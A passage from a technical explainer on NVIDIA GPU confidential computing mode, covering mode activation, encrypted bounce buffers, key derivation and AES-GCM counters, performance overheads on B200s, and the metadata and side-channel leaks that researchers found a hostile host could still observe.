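| NVLink | The NVLink firewall blocks other GPUs | Gu and colleagues could use only one GPU in their confidential VM |
| A program on the GPU writing to system memory | The write causes a fault | Gu and colleagues worked out the engines' roles from patents and driver activity |

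Anyone who relies on confidential mode to protect weights is therefore mostly trusting NVIDIA's account of its own hardware. NVIDIA has strong commercial reasons to get this right, and nothing Gu and colleagues found contradicts its account. But the register window is the best tested, and there is only indirect evidence that confidential mode closes the window most useful for copying weights.

### How the host turns the mode on

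The host decides whether a GPU runs in confidential mode. NVIDIA describes the process in this order:

1. The host asks the GPU to turn the mode on. It can send the request over PCIe or through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that administrators use to manage a server remotely.
2. The GPU stores the setting in a memory chip that keeps its contents without power. Nothing else changes yet.
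3. The host resets the GPU.
4. As the GPU restarts, its firmware erases the memory and the internal state.
5. The firmware sets up the firewall and only then turns on the PCIe connection.
6. The driver in the confidential VM sets up an encrypted session with the GPU and obtains its attestation report.
7. Once the GPU has passed attestation, it accepts CUDA programs.

NVIDIA's sources differ on which processor sets the mode. According to Gu and colleagues, it is the Foundation Security Processor, which starts first, in an NVIDIA talk, but SEC2 in NVIDIA's patents. They conclude that the difference doesn't affect security, because both processors are in the part of the GPU that the owner has to trust.

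The reset is needed because changing the mode on a running GPU would be unsafe in either direction. If the host could turn the mode on while the GPU was running, the GPU might keep settings that the host had tampered with. If the host could turn it off during use, it would disable the firewall while the weights were still in memory. A reset returns the GPU to a known state with no data left to read.

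The order of steps 4 and 5 matters just as much, because a host can reset the GPU at any time, even while a model is running. The reset stops the model, but the GPU's memory should be empty by the time it can be reached over the bus again.

In large clusters, software changes the GPUs' confidential computing mode. NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* describes a tool for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many servers. The administrator chooses a mode for the whole cluster or for one server, and the tool applies it and resets the GPUs. The tool doesn't stop users' programs first, so the administrator has to make sure none are running. Afterward, the tool labels each server with the requested mode and the mode last applied, which differ if the change fails.

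Those labels help an honest administrator, but the host's software writes them, so the owner of the weights has to rely on attestation instead.

### Erasing memory between users

The GPU's firmware erases the memory at every reset, so a customer doesn't have to trust the cloud provider to do it. The provider still has to start the reset, but it would gain nothing by skipping it, because the firewall would stay up.

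Each session between the driver and the GPU depends on secret keys, which the driver loses if it shuts down. The GPU then won't start a new session until a reset has erased its memory. Without this reset, a different driver could connect to a GPU that still held the previous user's weights.

NVIDIA's driver normally shuts the GPU down when no program is using it, so NVIDIA tells operators to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded. If the driver does unload, the confidential VM has to load the model again after the reset.

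The GPU also erases memory while it is running. When a program frees pages, the driver sends SEC2 a command to overwrite them. The driver signs the command so the host can't change it, but the host can still see it and interfere with the completion signal. The reset protects one customer's data from the next customer, and overwriting freed pages extends that protection to programs that use the GPU one after another within the same confidential VM.

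### Debug ports and performance counters

Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the GPU also disables JTAG in confidential mode. JTAG is a standard connection for testing and debugging electronics, and on many chips, a person with the right equipment can use it to examine the internal state while the chip is running.

The BMC is a greater concern in a data centre, because it works over the network and doesn't depend on the server's main operating system. A technician can normally use it to control the server's screen and keyboard, turn off the power, update firmware and collect information from the GPUs. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks every route from the BMC to a customer's data and reports only general information about the card's health. The BMC can still request a change of mode or turn off the power, but neither exposes the weights.

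Performance counters record how often hardware events such as memory accesses happen. Developers use them to find out why a program is slow. The counts don't contain weights, but their pattern over time can reveal what a program is doing, so the GPU turns the counters off. As a result, profiling tools such as NVIDIA's Nsight Systems don't work in confidential mode.

### What the developer-tools mode reopens

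NVIDIA offers a third setting between on and off, called developer-tools mode, so that developers can find out why a program runs slowly in confidential mode. In this mode, the program follows the same steps as in full confidential mode, but the performance counters work.

NVIDIA's descriptions of what else changes don't agree. In its announcement of the early-access release, NVIDIA calls the mode partial, "with security protections disabled". Nertney and Mandakolathur later wrote that all the encryption stays on and only the counters are reopened. A catalogue page that NVIDIA updated in September 2026 largely matches their account but adds that the mode unblocks debugging as well as profiling.

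The later descriptions are probably more accurate, since they agree on the encryption and came after NVIDIA finished the feature. Even so, debugging could expose much more than profiling, because debuggers commonly let a developer inspect a program's memory. NVIDIA doesn't say how far this access goes or whether the host can use it. Gu and colleagues' scan compared only full confidential mode with confidential mode turned off.

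Developer-tools mode also removes a safeguard at start-up. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU in developer-tools mode already has this mark when it starts, so a program can load weights onto it before anyone has checked it. Attestation fails on such a GPU and identifies the mode, according to the same notes. An owner who releases the decryption key only after successful attestation therefore won't send weights to a GPU in this mode by mistake.

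## How encrypted bounce buffers carry data

After the GPU passes attestation and the owner releases the decryption key, the weights are in the confidential VM's private memory and must be copied to the GPU. On an ordinary server, the GPU's copy engine would fetch them by DMA. In confidential mode, the CPU blocks devices from accessing the VM's private memory, and the GPU's firewall blocks all access over the bus to the protected region of GPU memory, including access by the VM.

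The VM and the GPU exchange data through shared memory. A confidential VM can mark some of its pages as shared, and the CPU doesn't encrypt those pages with the VM's key. The GPU can access them through DMA, but the host can also read and change them. As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, the contents stay confidential if the sender encrypts them first. A bounce buffer is a region of this shared memory that holds encrypted data until the other side copies it out. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still relied on bounce buffers as of driver version 590, according to Gu and colleagues, although encrypting the PCIe link itself could eventually make them unnecessary.

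### From the VM to the GPU

A block of weights takes this route:

1. The program that serves the model asks CUDA to copy the block to the GPU. The block is in private memory, where the VM's own software sees plaintext.
2. CUDA's driver encrypts a piece of the block on the CPU and computes an authentication tag for it.
3. The driver puts the ciphertext and the tag in the bounce buffer and tells a copy engine where to find them.
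4. The copy engine fetches them over PCIe by DMA.
5. The copy engine computes the tag again with its own copy of the key. If the two tags differ, the copy fails with an error.
6. If the tags match, the copy engine writes the decrypted piece into the protected region, and the driver can reuse the buffer for the next piece.

The host can watch steps 3 and 4, but it sees only ciphertext. This encryption is separate from the CPU's encryption of the VM's memory. The GPU doesn't have the VM's memory key, so it couldn't decrypt what the CPU stores in private memory.

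Part of this sequence is inferred, because CUDA's driver is closed source. The driver calls OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, so Gu and colleagues substituted a modified version that recorded every call. They could identify the keys the driver used but couldn't see how it organised the transfer, and they present their description of the path the weights take as informed speculation.

### From the GPU back to the VM

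While a model is serving users, the GPU mainly returns generated text to the VM. The copy engine encrypts the data inside the GPU, writes the ciphertext and tag to the bounce buffer, and signals that it has finished. Software in the VM then checks the tag and decrypts the data. In transfers that the GSP handles, Gu and colleagues saw the driver copy the ciphertext into private memory before decrypting it. Copying it first prevents the host from changing the ciphertext while the driver checks it.

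Asad and Grunseid (2026) observed this return path in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to a confidential VM and counted 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption function, which processed 8.44 GiB in total. The average call handled about 517 KB, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. They don't explain the extra 2%, which may be status messages.

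The trace supports the account that Gu and colleagues had to infer. In it, the driver splits a large copy into pieces of about half a megabyte, and the CPU decrypts each piece in software. If the driver sends weights to the GPU in pieces of the same size, a 140 GB model needs about 270,000 of them.

Linux has a general-purpose bounce buffer for confidential VMs, but Asad and Grunseid found that only disk and network traffic used it. NVIDIA's driver manages separate buffers for the GPU.

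### The SPDM session and its 44 keys

The confidential VM and the GPU need the same keys, and every message between them passes through the host. When NVIDIA's kernel driver starts in the VM, it opens a session with the GSP using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. The session includes a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret even when others can read their messages.

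In the simplest form of the exchange, both sides use two public numbers, *g* and a large prime *p*. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*ᵃ mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g*ᵃ by *p*. The GPU picks a secret *b* and sends *g*ᵇ mod *p*. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get *g*ᵃᵇ mod *p*. The host can read both messages but can't feasibly compute *a*, *b* or the result from them.

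A host could still try to impersonate the GPU and carry out the exchange itself. To prevent this, the device signs the SPDM exchange with a private key, and the driver can check the signature against certificates that lead back to NVIDIA.

The driver and the GPU then derive all their working keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 for an H100:

| Processor in the GPU | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
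|---|---|---|
| GSP | Management commands and replies | 2 |
| GSP | Small memory transfers by the driver | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults | 2 |
| SEC2 | Data and signed commands from CUDA programs and from kernel drivers | 4 |
| SEC2 | Commands to erase memory | 2 |
| Eight copy engines | Data in each direction, with separate keys for CUDA programs and kernel drivers | 32 |

Each copy engine has four keys, one for each direction of transfer at each of two privilege levels. A CUDA program that loads weights uses the key for transfers to the GPU at its own privilege level. The CUDA driver gets that key from NVIDIA's kernel driver.

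With separate keys, an attacker who obtains one can't read data encrypted with the others. The host also can't send the VM's own message back to it as if it came from the GPU, since the GPU would have used a different key. But separate keys don't help if an attacker learns the shared secret from which all 44 are derived, or takes over the kernel driver that holds the keys.

Earlier NVIDIA drivers signed memory-erasure commands with a key that they also used for other kernel work. Newer drivers have a signing key and an encryption key dedicated to these commands, but Gu and colleagues found that the driver so far uses only the signing key.

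According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the keys are in storage that the hypervisor can't access, and they disappear when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets. After that, the host can't read ciphertext it saved from the earlier session without breaking the encryption.

### How the counters expose a replayed block

The encryption method is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. AES is a standard cipher that encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and GCM is a way of using AES to encrypt longer messages and produce the authentication tag. Each message also needs an initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit number that must never repeat under the same key.

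AES-GCM uses the key and the IV to generate a stream of random-looking bits, then combines the stream with the message. For the *i*th 16-byte part of a message,

*C*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ⊕ AES(*K*, IV, *i*),

where *P*ᵢ is the plaintext, *C*ᵢ is the ciphertext, *K* is the key, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ.

If the sender used the same key and IV for two messages, the stream would be the same for both. Anyone who combined the two ciphertexts would cancel it out:

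*C*ᵢ ⊕ *C*′ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ⊕ *P*′ᵢ.

A host that knew one of the messages could then read the other. This would be a practical danger because a host can often guess some of the traffic, such as the weights of a well-known open model.

NVIDIA avoids repeating an IV by using it as a counter. The driver and the copy engine each keep their own count for a channel and increase it after every message. The receiver checks each message using its own count and ignores any IV sent with it.

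Suppose both counters are at 41. The driver encrypts block A with 41, and the copy engine accepts it. Both counters move to 42, but the host has kept a copy of A's ciphertext and tag. The driver then encrypts block B with 42 and puts it in the bounce buffer, where the host replaces it with the old copy of A. The copy engine uses 42 to compute a tag for the ciphertext in the buffer. A's tag was computed with 41, so the two tags don't match and the copy engine rejects the block.

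Without the counter, a second copy of A would pass the check in place of B, and the model would run with the wrong weights. The counter also catches blocks that the host drops or reorders. The host can stop a transfer in any of these ways, but it can't make the GPU accept the wrong data.

According to Gu and colleagues, channels that use the same copy engine share its keys, but each channel keeps its own counters. Two channels could therefore reach the same count under the same key. Part of the IV presumably identifies the channel, because otherwise the keystream would repeat.

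### Key rotation and exhausted counters

A counter can't restart under the same key without repeating IVs, so the two sides need a new key when it runs out. Replacing keys during a session is called key rotation. Nertney and Mandakolathur give the limit as 2⁹⁶ − 1 values. At 10 GB/s and 517 KB per message, a channel would use about 19,000 values a second, so its counter would last more than 10¹⁷ years.

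NVIDIA nevertheless lists exhausted counters as a known problem, so the usable part of the counter must be much shorter. NVIDIA calls its IVs deterministic, which in the AES-GCM standard means that some bits identify the sender and the rest count messages. If 32 bits counted messages, for example, the same channel would run out of IVs after about two and a half days of continuous traffic. NVIDIA's release notes don't specify how many bits count messages.

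A second reason to rotate keys is that AES-GCM gradually weakens as one key encrypts more data. Cryptographers measure this as the attacker's advantage, which is how much better than chance an attacker could distinguish the ciphertext from random bits. A standard estimate for *n* blocks of 16 bytes is

advantage ≈ *n*² / 2¹²⁹.

Loading 140 GB of weights uses 8.75 billion blocks, which gives an attacker an advantage of about 10⁻¹⁹. A year of nonstop traffic at 10 GB/s under one key would raise it to about 6 in 10 million. A cautious administrator would want a lower figure, but an attacker with that advantage would still be far from able to read the weights. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions*, part of the reference for its GPU management library, includes a minimum and a maximum attacker advantage for the rotation threshold, so administrators can apparently choose how cautious to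 be.

Rotation wasn't available at first. In the notes for its first general release on the H100, NVIDIA listed the feature as missing and warned that an exhausted counter would crash the application. By August 2025, NVIDIA's notes listed three set-ups that still lacked rotation:

- a single B200 in a confidential VM
- a single RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition
- eight Hopper GPUs in Protected PCIe mode

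Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in the same month that NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically, which can only be true of the other modes.

NVIDIA warns that in Protected PCIe mode, an exhausted counter crashes the application, and someone with full rights on the host could collect ciphertext over a long period and try to break it or find the key. Getting new keys in that mode requires shutting down the confidential VM, starting it again, and reloading the model. Given the estimate above, an operator is more likely to notice the crash than to lose model weights through an overused key.

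### How commands travel

Commands to the GPU also need protection, because a host that could rewrite them could alter a computation without touching the data. NVIDIA's kernel driver encrypts the contents of each management command, adds a tag and a sequence number, and sends the result to the GSP through a queue in shared memory. The GSP checks the message, decrypts it, carries out the command and encrypts its reply with a different key. The host can still read some of the information around the command.

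For housekeeping, the driver also asks the GSP to make small reads and writes in protected memory that the driver would make itself through BAR2 on an ordinary GPU. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 of these transfers over the life of one confidential VM, 3,941 of them writes and 453 reads. The largest were 4,096 bytes, so together they came to at most 18 MB. The model weights travel through the copy engines rather than this path.

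CUDA programs generate far more commands, because running a model means launching many small programs on the GPU in quick succession. Normally the CPU writes the settings for each launch straight to the GPU through a BAR. Gu and colleagues expect that in confidential mode, CUDA's driver encrypts the settings and SEC2 or another security processor fetches them. Asad and Grunseid instead say every launch goes through the encrypted channel to the GSP. Asad and Grunseid traced requests from the CPU to the GSP, but neither team could see inside CUDA's driver, so it isn't settled which processor receives a launch. In both accounts, the launch crosses the bus encrypted.

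### On-demand paging

CUDA programs can use Unified Virtual Memory, which gives each piece of data one address and lets the driver move its page to whichever processor is using it, the CPU or the GPU. In confidential mode, each page moves through a bounce buffer. The sending side encrypts the page, and the receiving side checks and decrypts it.

The driver must also send commands to the GPU with each page's new location. These commands contain memory addresses and change the GPU's page tables, so they must be both secret and authentic. The driver normally writes them to a queue that the GPU reads, but in confidential mode the queue is in the protected region, where the driver can't write.

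SEC2 gets around this at start-up. The driver signs a fixed set of commands, which don't need encryption because they contain no secrets. SEC2 verifies the signature and uses the commands to set up 16 channels inside the protected region. Each channel begins with a fixed instruction to fetch, decrypt and run the next batch of encrypted commands. After that, the driver only has to put encrypted batches in a bounce buffer.

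Some programs use paging without requesting it. On an ordinary server, programs often pin system memory to speed up copying. In confidential mode, the GPU can't read those pages directly, so CUDA treats newly allocated pinned memory as memory that moves on demand. If a program tries to pin memory it has already allocated, CUDA returns an error, according to NVIDIA's operations guide. Asad and Grunseid recommend that programs stop requesting pinned memory in this mode, since it brings no benefit.

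### How fast the buffer is

When confidential mode was new in 2023, NVIDIA put the transfer rate between CPU and GPU at about 4 GB/s and said the CPU's encryption speed limited it. At that rate, 140 GB of weights takes 35 seconds to load.

Asad and Grunseid measured a B200, which has room for all 140 GB. The rate depended heavily on the size of each transfer:

| Size of each transfer | Rate | Time for 140 GB |
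|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | about 18 minutes |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | 75 seconds |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s | 28 seconds |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | 19 seconds |
| 16 MB | 9.41 GB/s | 15 seconds |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | 14.5 seconds |

Small transfers are slow because setting up the cipher takes 3 to 6 microseconds, no matter how little data follows. Software that loads weights normally copies them in large blocks, so the last two rows show realistic speeds for that task. Those speeds are more than twice NVIDIA's 2023 figure.

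Elsewhere in the same paper, however, Asad and Grunseid give a rate of 3.5 GB/s to the GPU in confidential mode, against 51.6 GB/s without it. At those rates, the same weights would take 40 seconds and 2.7 seconds to transfer. They don't explain why these figures differ from their table. The table is probably the better guide to a single GPU, because a separate test in the paper gave a similar 10.2 GB/s, but given the lower figure, an operator should measure the rate before relying on either.

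The CPU is still the bottleneck. One core of the test server could encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s, and NVIDIA's software used only about one core per GPU. With 16 threads instead of one, the transfer rate to the GPU fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. Each GPU can use its own core, so splitting a model between two GPUs should roughly halve the loading time. NVIDIA advises operators to use OpenSSL 3.5 or newer, which encrypts faster on recent CPUs. Newer OpenSSL versions and faster CPUs may account for much of the improvement since 2023.

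A company that keeps a model loaded for days will hardly notice an extra 12 seconds at the start.

### The effect on inference speed

Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on one server with two Intel CPUs and eight B200s, using the same GPUs, disks and model files. In one run, the GPUs were in confidential mode and Intel TDX protected the virtual machine; in the other, both protections were off. They restarted the server between runs because leftover programs could distort the results. One early run without a restart showed a 16% loss for a workload whose true loss was 2%.

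Most of the cost on a single GPU came from launching work. A launch took 3.45 microseconds with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on, an increase of about 12 microseconds. To see how this adds up, they wrote a small program that imitates a language model producing one token (a word or part of a word), which took about 181 launches:

| How the program submits its work | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Increase |
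|---|---|---|---|
| One launch at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 141% |
| All launches recorded and submitted together | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 4% |

The second method, called a CUDA graph, removes nearly all of the delay because the CPU sends one command instead of 181. Asad and Grunseid estimate the delay per token as the number of launches times 12 microseconds. For the first row, that gives about 2,200 microseconds, but the measured delay was 3,714, so a launch can add more than 12 microseconds. They treat 12 microseconds as a minimum, having measured about 31 on an eight-GPU system.

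The second large slowdown comes from reading the results. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the software must wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. On SGLang, a popular open-source serving program, this wait reduced the output of an 8-billion-parameter model by 34% to 39%. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread removes most of the delay.

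Asad and Grunseid's results for complete models vary widely with the software:

| Set-up | Model | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, vLLM without patches | Qwen3.5-9B | 33% |
| One B200, SGLang without patches | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| One B200, SGLang with patches | Qwen2.5-72B | Less than 1% in most tests, 6.5% in the worst |
| Four B200s, SGLang with patches | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, SGLang with patches | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |

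The Qwen2.5-72B result is the closest to the 70-billion-parameter example, although that test used a compressed version of the model.

With several GPUs, encrypting the NVLink traffic between them adds overhead that patches can't remove. The overhead is greatest in the first stage of a request, when the GPUs process the user's whole prompt, so requests with short answers slow down most. On eight B200s, the performance loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048, though single runs like these can be off by about two percentage points. Training requires constant traffic between GPUs, and each training step took 11% to 24% longer.

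NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) reports similar results for a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, on a server with B300s and patched serving software. Across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, the loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5% and averaged 3.9%. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 results reached that level. NVIDIA attributes the loss mainly to slower launches, as Asad and Grunseid do, and to the lower transfer rate from the CPU to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid consider that transfer rate a problem only during loading, provided that the weights and the key-value cache then stay on the GPU. They instead blame the wait for each token's copy back to the CPU.

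NVIDIA sells the hardware, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both probably have an interest in reporting small losses. But their figures agree closely, and Asad and Grunseid also published the poor results from unpatched software. A well-configured server will probably lose a few percent of its performance, and one that still runs unpatched software could lose a third or more.

Confidential mode also interferes with the tools that normally reveal such a problem. CUDA's usual timers become unreliable, and Asad and Grunseid saw them return negative durations. Some serving software uses those timers to choose the fastest version of a GPU program, so it can choose a slow one without warning. Patched versions of the software read a different clock on the GPU.

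The slow path to the CPU matters most for services that move data in and out of GPU memory while they run. Some keep inactive users' key-value caches in system memory to free space on the GPU. In the running example, one user's cache for a long context is about 40 GB. The user would wait about 4 seconds for it to return to a B200 at the best rate measured in confidential mode, compared with 0.8 seconds without confidential mode.

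## What the host can still see and alter

Encrypted bounce buffers hide the data a confidential VM sends to its GPU. But the host can read and write the memory that holds the buffers, so it can still see when messages pass, how long they are, and anything the driver leaves unencrypted beside them.

Gu and colleagues examined what a hostile host could do with this access. They recovered no plaintext weights, but they couldn't inspect the path that carries them, because it runs through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software.

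### Six paths on an H100

Gu and colleagues used a server with eight H100s and two 84-core AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP. Its confidential mode didn't support several GPUs in one VM, so they passed a single H100 through to each confidential VM. One VM ran driver 550.54.15 and CUDA 12.4 on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4. The other ran driver 570.86.15 and CUDA 12.8 on Ubuntu 22.04.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers, so the team could add code that recorded where each message went and which key protected it. They decoded 1,588 types of management command using definitions from NVIDIA's development kit. Then they examined the shared memory from the host's position to see what was readable. They knew both sides of the communication, which a real attacker wouldn't, so their results show what is exposed rather than how easily an attacker could use it.

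The paper identifies six paths between the VM and the GPU and rates each for confidentiality (whether the host can learn something) and integrity (whether the host can change something). In the table, "low risk" is the paper's label for a potential weakness rather than a confirmed one.

| Path | What it carries | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management commands and replies | Confirmed leak: queue metadata | Low risk: the host might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
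| Small transfers through the GSP | The driver's housekeeping data | Low risk: timing hints at size | No problem found |
| Memory faults | Error reports from the GPU | Low risk: the position of the latest report | No problem found |
| On-demand paging | Pages and changes to page tables | Confirmed leak: the queue used at start-up | Low risk: the host might redirect that queue |
| Memory erasure | Commands to overwrite freed pages | Confirmed leak: the commands are readable | Low risk: the host can change completion signals |
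| CUDA | Weights, GPU programs and launches | Unknown | Unknown |

### Management commands

The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GSP, but most of the metadata in the queue is in plaintext. The host can therefore see when the driver issues a command and when the GSP has processed it. Long commands take up more than one slot in the queue, and Gu and colleagues found that they could identify the type of such a command with high accuracy from the number of slots. Since the GSP handles start-up and resource allocation, a host that watches the queue over time could probably work out when a program starts, allocates memory and exits.

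The host can also alter the metadata, which might make the receiver process commands in the wrong order, process one twice or skip one. The host doesn't have the session key, so the GSP would reject any command it wrote or edited.

It is unclear how much damage reordering commands could do. Each command has a sequence number, and the copy engines' counters already block replayed data. If the GSP enforces its sequence numbers as strictly, it would refuse a repeated or misplaced command, and the host could only stall the GPU. Gu and colleagues say only that such changes may partially undermine integrity. They recommend encrypting the metadata as well as the contents, which would take some redesign because each side currently reads the metadata to find out that a message is waiting.

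### The timing of small transfers

Gu and colleagues also timed the driver's 4,394 small transfers through the GSP. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the fixed time needed to make the request was longer than the time needed to move the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host that timed the requests and replies could tell large transfers from small ones.

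This leak is very small. Telling two sizes apart reveals at most one bit per transfer, or about 550 bytes in total, and none of these transfers carry weights. The measurements come from the driver inside the VM, and a host timing the same events from outside would probably get a noisier signal.

The proposed fix is to make every request take the same time or to add random delays, but this may not be enough to hide transfer sizes. AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as the plaintext, and the host can read the buffer where the ciphertext arrives, so the driver would probably have to pad small transfers too.

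### Fault reports

Gu and colleagues wrote a CUDA program that deliberately caused memory faults to trace the encrypted reports that the GSP sends to the driver. Each report has an authentication tag, so the driver can detect any change the host makes to it. The host can still read the BAR0 register that holds the position of the latest report, so it can tell that a fault has happened, but not where or why.

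Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare, and they don't propose a specific fix. Faults are rare in programs that fault only when they have a bug, but with on-demand paging, the GPU also faults when it needs a page that isn't in its memory. Confidential mode uses on-demand paging for newly allocated pinned memory. For programs that rely on this paging, the register could give the host a rough count of page movements.

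### Paging and memory erasure

The host can read the signed commands that set up on-demand paging, but this does little harm because they contain no secrets. However, the queue that gives SEC2 the locations of these commands is neither signed nor encrypted, and neither are the completion signals, which the driver uses to detect when SEC2 has finished.

A host could use the queue to direct SEC2 to commands the host had written. SEC2 would check the signature and refuse to run them, so the host would disrupt the VM without taking control of the GPU. In an earlier version of their paper, Gu and colleagues called this denial of service, which is outside the threat model. In the published version, they make the same observation but count the readable queue as a breach of confidentiality and the redirection as a partial threat to integrity. They recommend encrypting the queue and the signals.

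Much less is exposed to the host once paging is running, because the later channels have their queues in the protected region and the copy engines encrypt their completion signals.

Memory erasure has no such second stage. The driver divides a large area into chunks and sends SEC2 a signed but readable command for each, so the host can see when a program releases memory. SEC2 would reject an altered command. SEC2's completion signals are unprotected because SEC2 can't encrypt and the session has no key for messages from SEC2 to the driver.

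If the host suppressed a signal, the driver might wait indefinitely. A false signal could be worse, because the driver might then reuse pages that SEC2 hadn't yet erased. The old data would still be behind the GPU's firewall, so the danger would be limited to programs in the same confidential VM, and a reset would erase everything before the next customer used the GPU. These consequences are inferred from the design; Gu and colleagues report only that a host could tamper with the signals.

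The researchers call for stronger protection of this channel and suspect that NVIDIA will eventually use the spare key to encrypt the commands. The signals are harder to protect, and the researchers ask NVIDIA to explain why SEC2 can't encrypt. One possible fix is to send SEC2's signals through a copy engine, which can encrypt them.

### The path that carries the weights

CUDA moves five kinds of data that need protection:

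- weights and other user data
- the code of programs that run on the GPU
- the arguments passed to those programs
- the settings for each launch
- the command queues

Gu and colleagues rate both the confidentiality and the integrity of this path as unknown. They saw CUDA's driver collect keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, as it would if it encrypted everything properly. Asad and Grunseid saw the CPU decrypting large copies from a B200 piece by piece, further evidence that the bulk data is encrypted. Neither result shows how CUDA protects its queues and signals.

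All five paths that the team could inspect expose something, if only timing or a position, and the sixth probably does too. The team wrote in its conference slides that confidential mode secures bulk data, "but not always the context around it". They think this is because much of NVIDIA's software was written before confidential mode, for a host it could trust, so NVIDIA has to update each path separately.

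### What volume and timing reveal about a model

Even perfect encryption of the CUDA path would leave the amount of data visible. When a 70-billion-parameter model loads at 16 bits per parameter, the host can count about 140 GB of ciphertext. A 140-billion-parameter model at 8 bits would produce the same total, though the timing of later traffic might help the host tell the two apart. The serving software also copies each new token back to the CPU, so by counting those copies the host could learn how long an answer is and how fast the model produced it.

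These inferences fall far short of recovering the weights. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed deep learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe buses, and they expect encrypting both buses to make this harder.

The newer Blackwell studies measure speed and don't test for leaks. One of them, Yin and Wang (2026), found on two Blackwell platforms that encrypted copies within one CUDA context don't overlap and that small copies have a fixed time overhead. That overhead is consistent with the H100 timings, in which small transfers of different sizes looked alike. The lack of overlap may help an observer, since separate transfers should be easier to interpret than simultaneous ones.

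Padding or delaying the traffic would hide more, but it would slow a connection that is already a bottleneck. Yin and Wang report a 13–27% loss of throughput when serving language models under TDX and confidential mode.

The host also carries the encrypted network traffic between the model and its users. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) tests how well an eavesdropper can use such traffic to identify the model, the category of prompt or the task that a group of AI agents is working on. The researchers recorded ten models responding to the same prompt 100 times each and compared how the responses arrived over time. Confidential mode doesn't address this leak, and anyone who can watch the network can exploit it. Many companies' model names are already public, so for them the category of a user's question is more sensitive.

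A host might also learn about a protected language model through side channels, which are indirect signs of what a computation is doing, such as its timing or power use. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), nobody has systematically studied side channels from attention patterns, the key-value cache or speculative decoding (drafting several tokens ahead to save time) in trusted environments.

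### Reading prompts from memory addresses

The most serious leak so far affects users' prompts on the CPU, before they reach the GPU. A program called a tokenizer converts the text into numbers the language model can read by looking up pieces of it in tables. A confidential VM encrypts those tables, but the host can still see which parts of memory the VM uses.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines what a host can learn about an Intel TDX VM in this way, and *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting attack. The tokenizer always makes the same lookups for the same text, so a host that has located the tokenizer's tables can turn a sequence of addresses back into words. The attack reconstructed prompts with over 90% similarity to the originals, across several model families and without modifying the VM.

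The attack doesn't expose weights. Lee and colleagues point out that the tokenizer is an unusually easy target because every step it takes depends on the text, whereas a model's main calculation is mostly matrix multiplications that don't branch. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception because they send each token to a few of many sub-networks. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an earlier attack, MoEcho, that inferred details of prompts from how busy each sub-network was.

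Intel states in its security announcement *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the VM can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidelines on side channels. In its own *TDXRay*, AMD classes the techniques as known behaviour outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protection. Hornetz and colleagues note that most confidential computing services also exclude side channels from their threat models, so preventing the attack falls to whoever writes the serving software.

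A standard defence is oblivious RAM, which shuffles data so that the addresses a program uses don't reveal what it is looking up. However, even a tuned version made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower and tripled the average wait for the first token. Lee and colleagues also tried running the tokenizer on the GPU, where the host can't see the addresses, but that was 632 times slower.

Because the tables never change, their own design, OTRO, can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle one while the others are in use. It also splits a long prompt into chunks and processes later chunks while the GPU works on earlier ones. On a TDX VM with an H100, the wait for the first token was no longer than without protection for prompts of realistic length on most of the models they tested. The host can still see how long a prompt is, so they suggest grouping requests by length.

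### Power and temperature

NVIDIA's management software reports a GPU's power use and temperature. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* describes Energon, an earlier attack that used these readings to identify a model's family and some of its design parameters without root access. In response, NVIDIA recommended turning the readings off in confidential computing deployments and on GPUs divided into hardware partitions.

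That advice protects against another program on the server, but less well against the host, which could measure the server's power draw by other means. That measurement would mix one GPU's power use with that of everything else in the machine.

### NVIDIA's response and driver flaws

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a reply, so it isn't clear whether newer drivers protect the queues and completion signals. But the dedicated keys for memory erasure show that NVIDIA has been revising this part of the driver.

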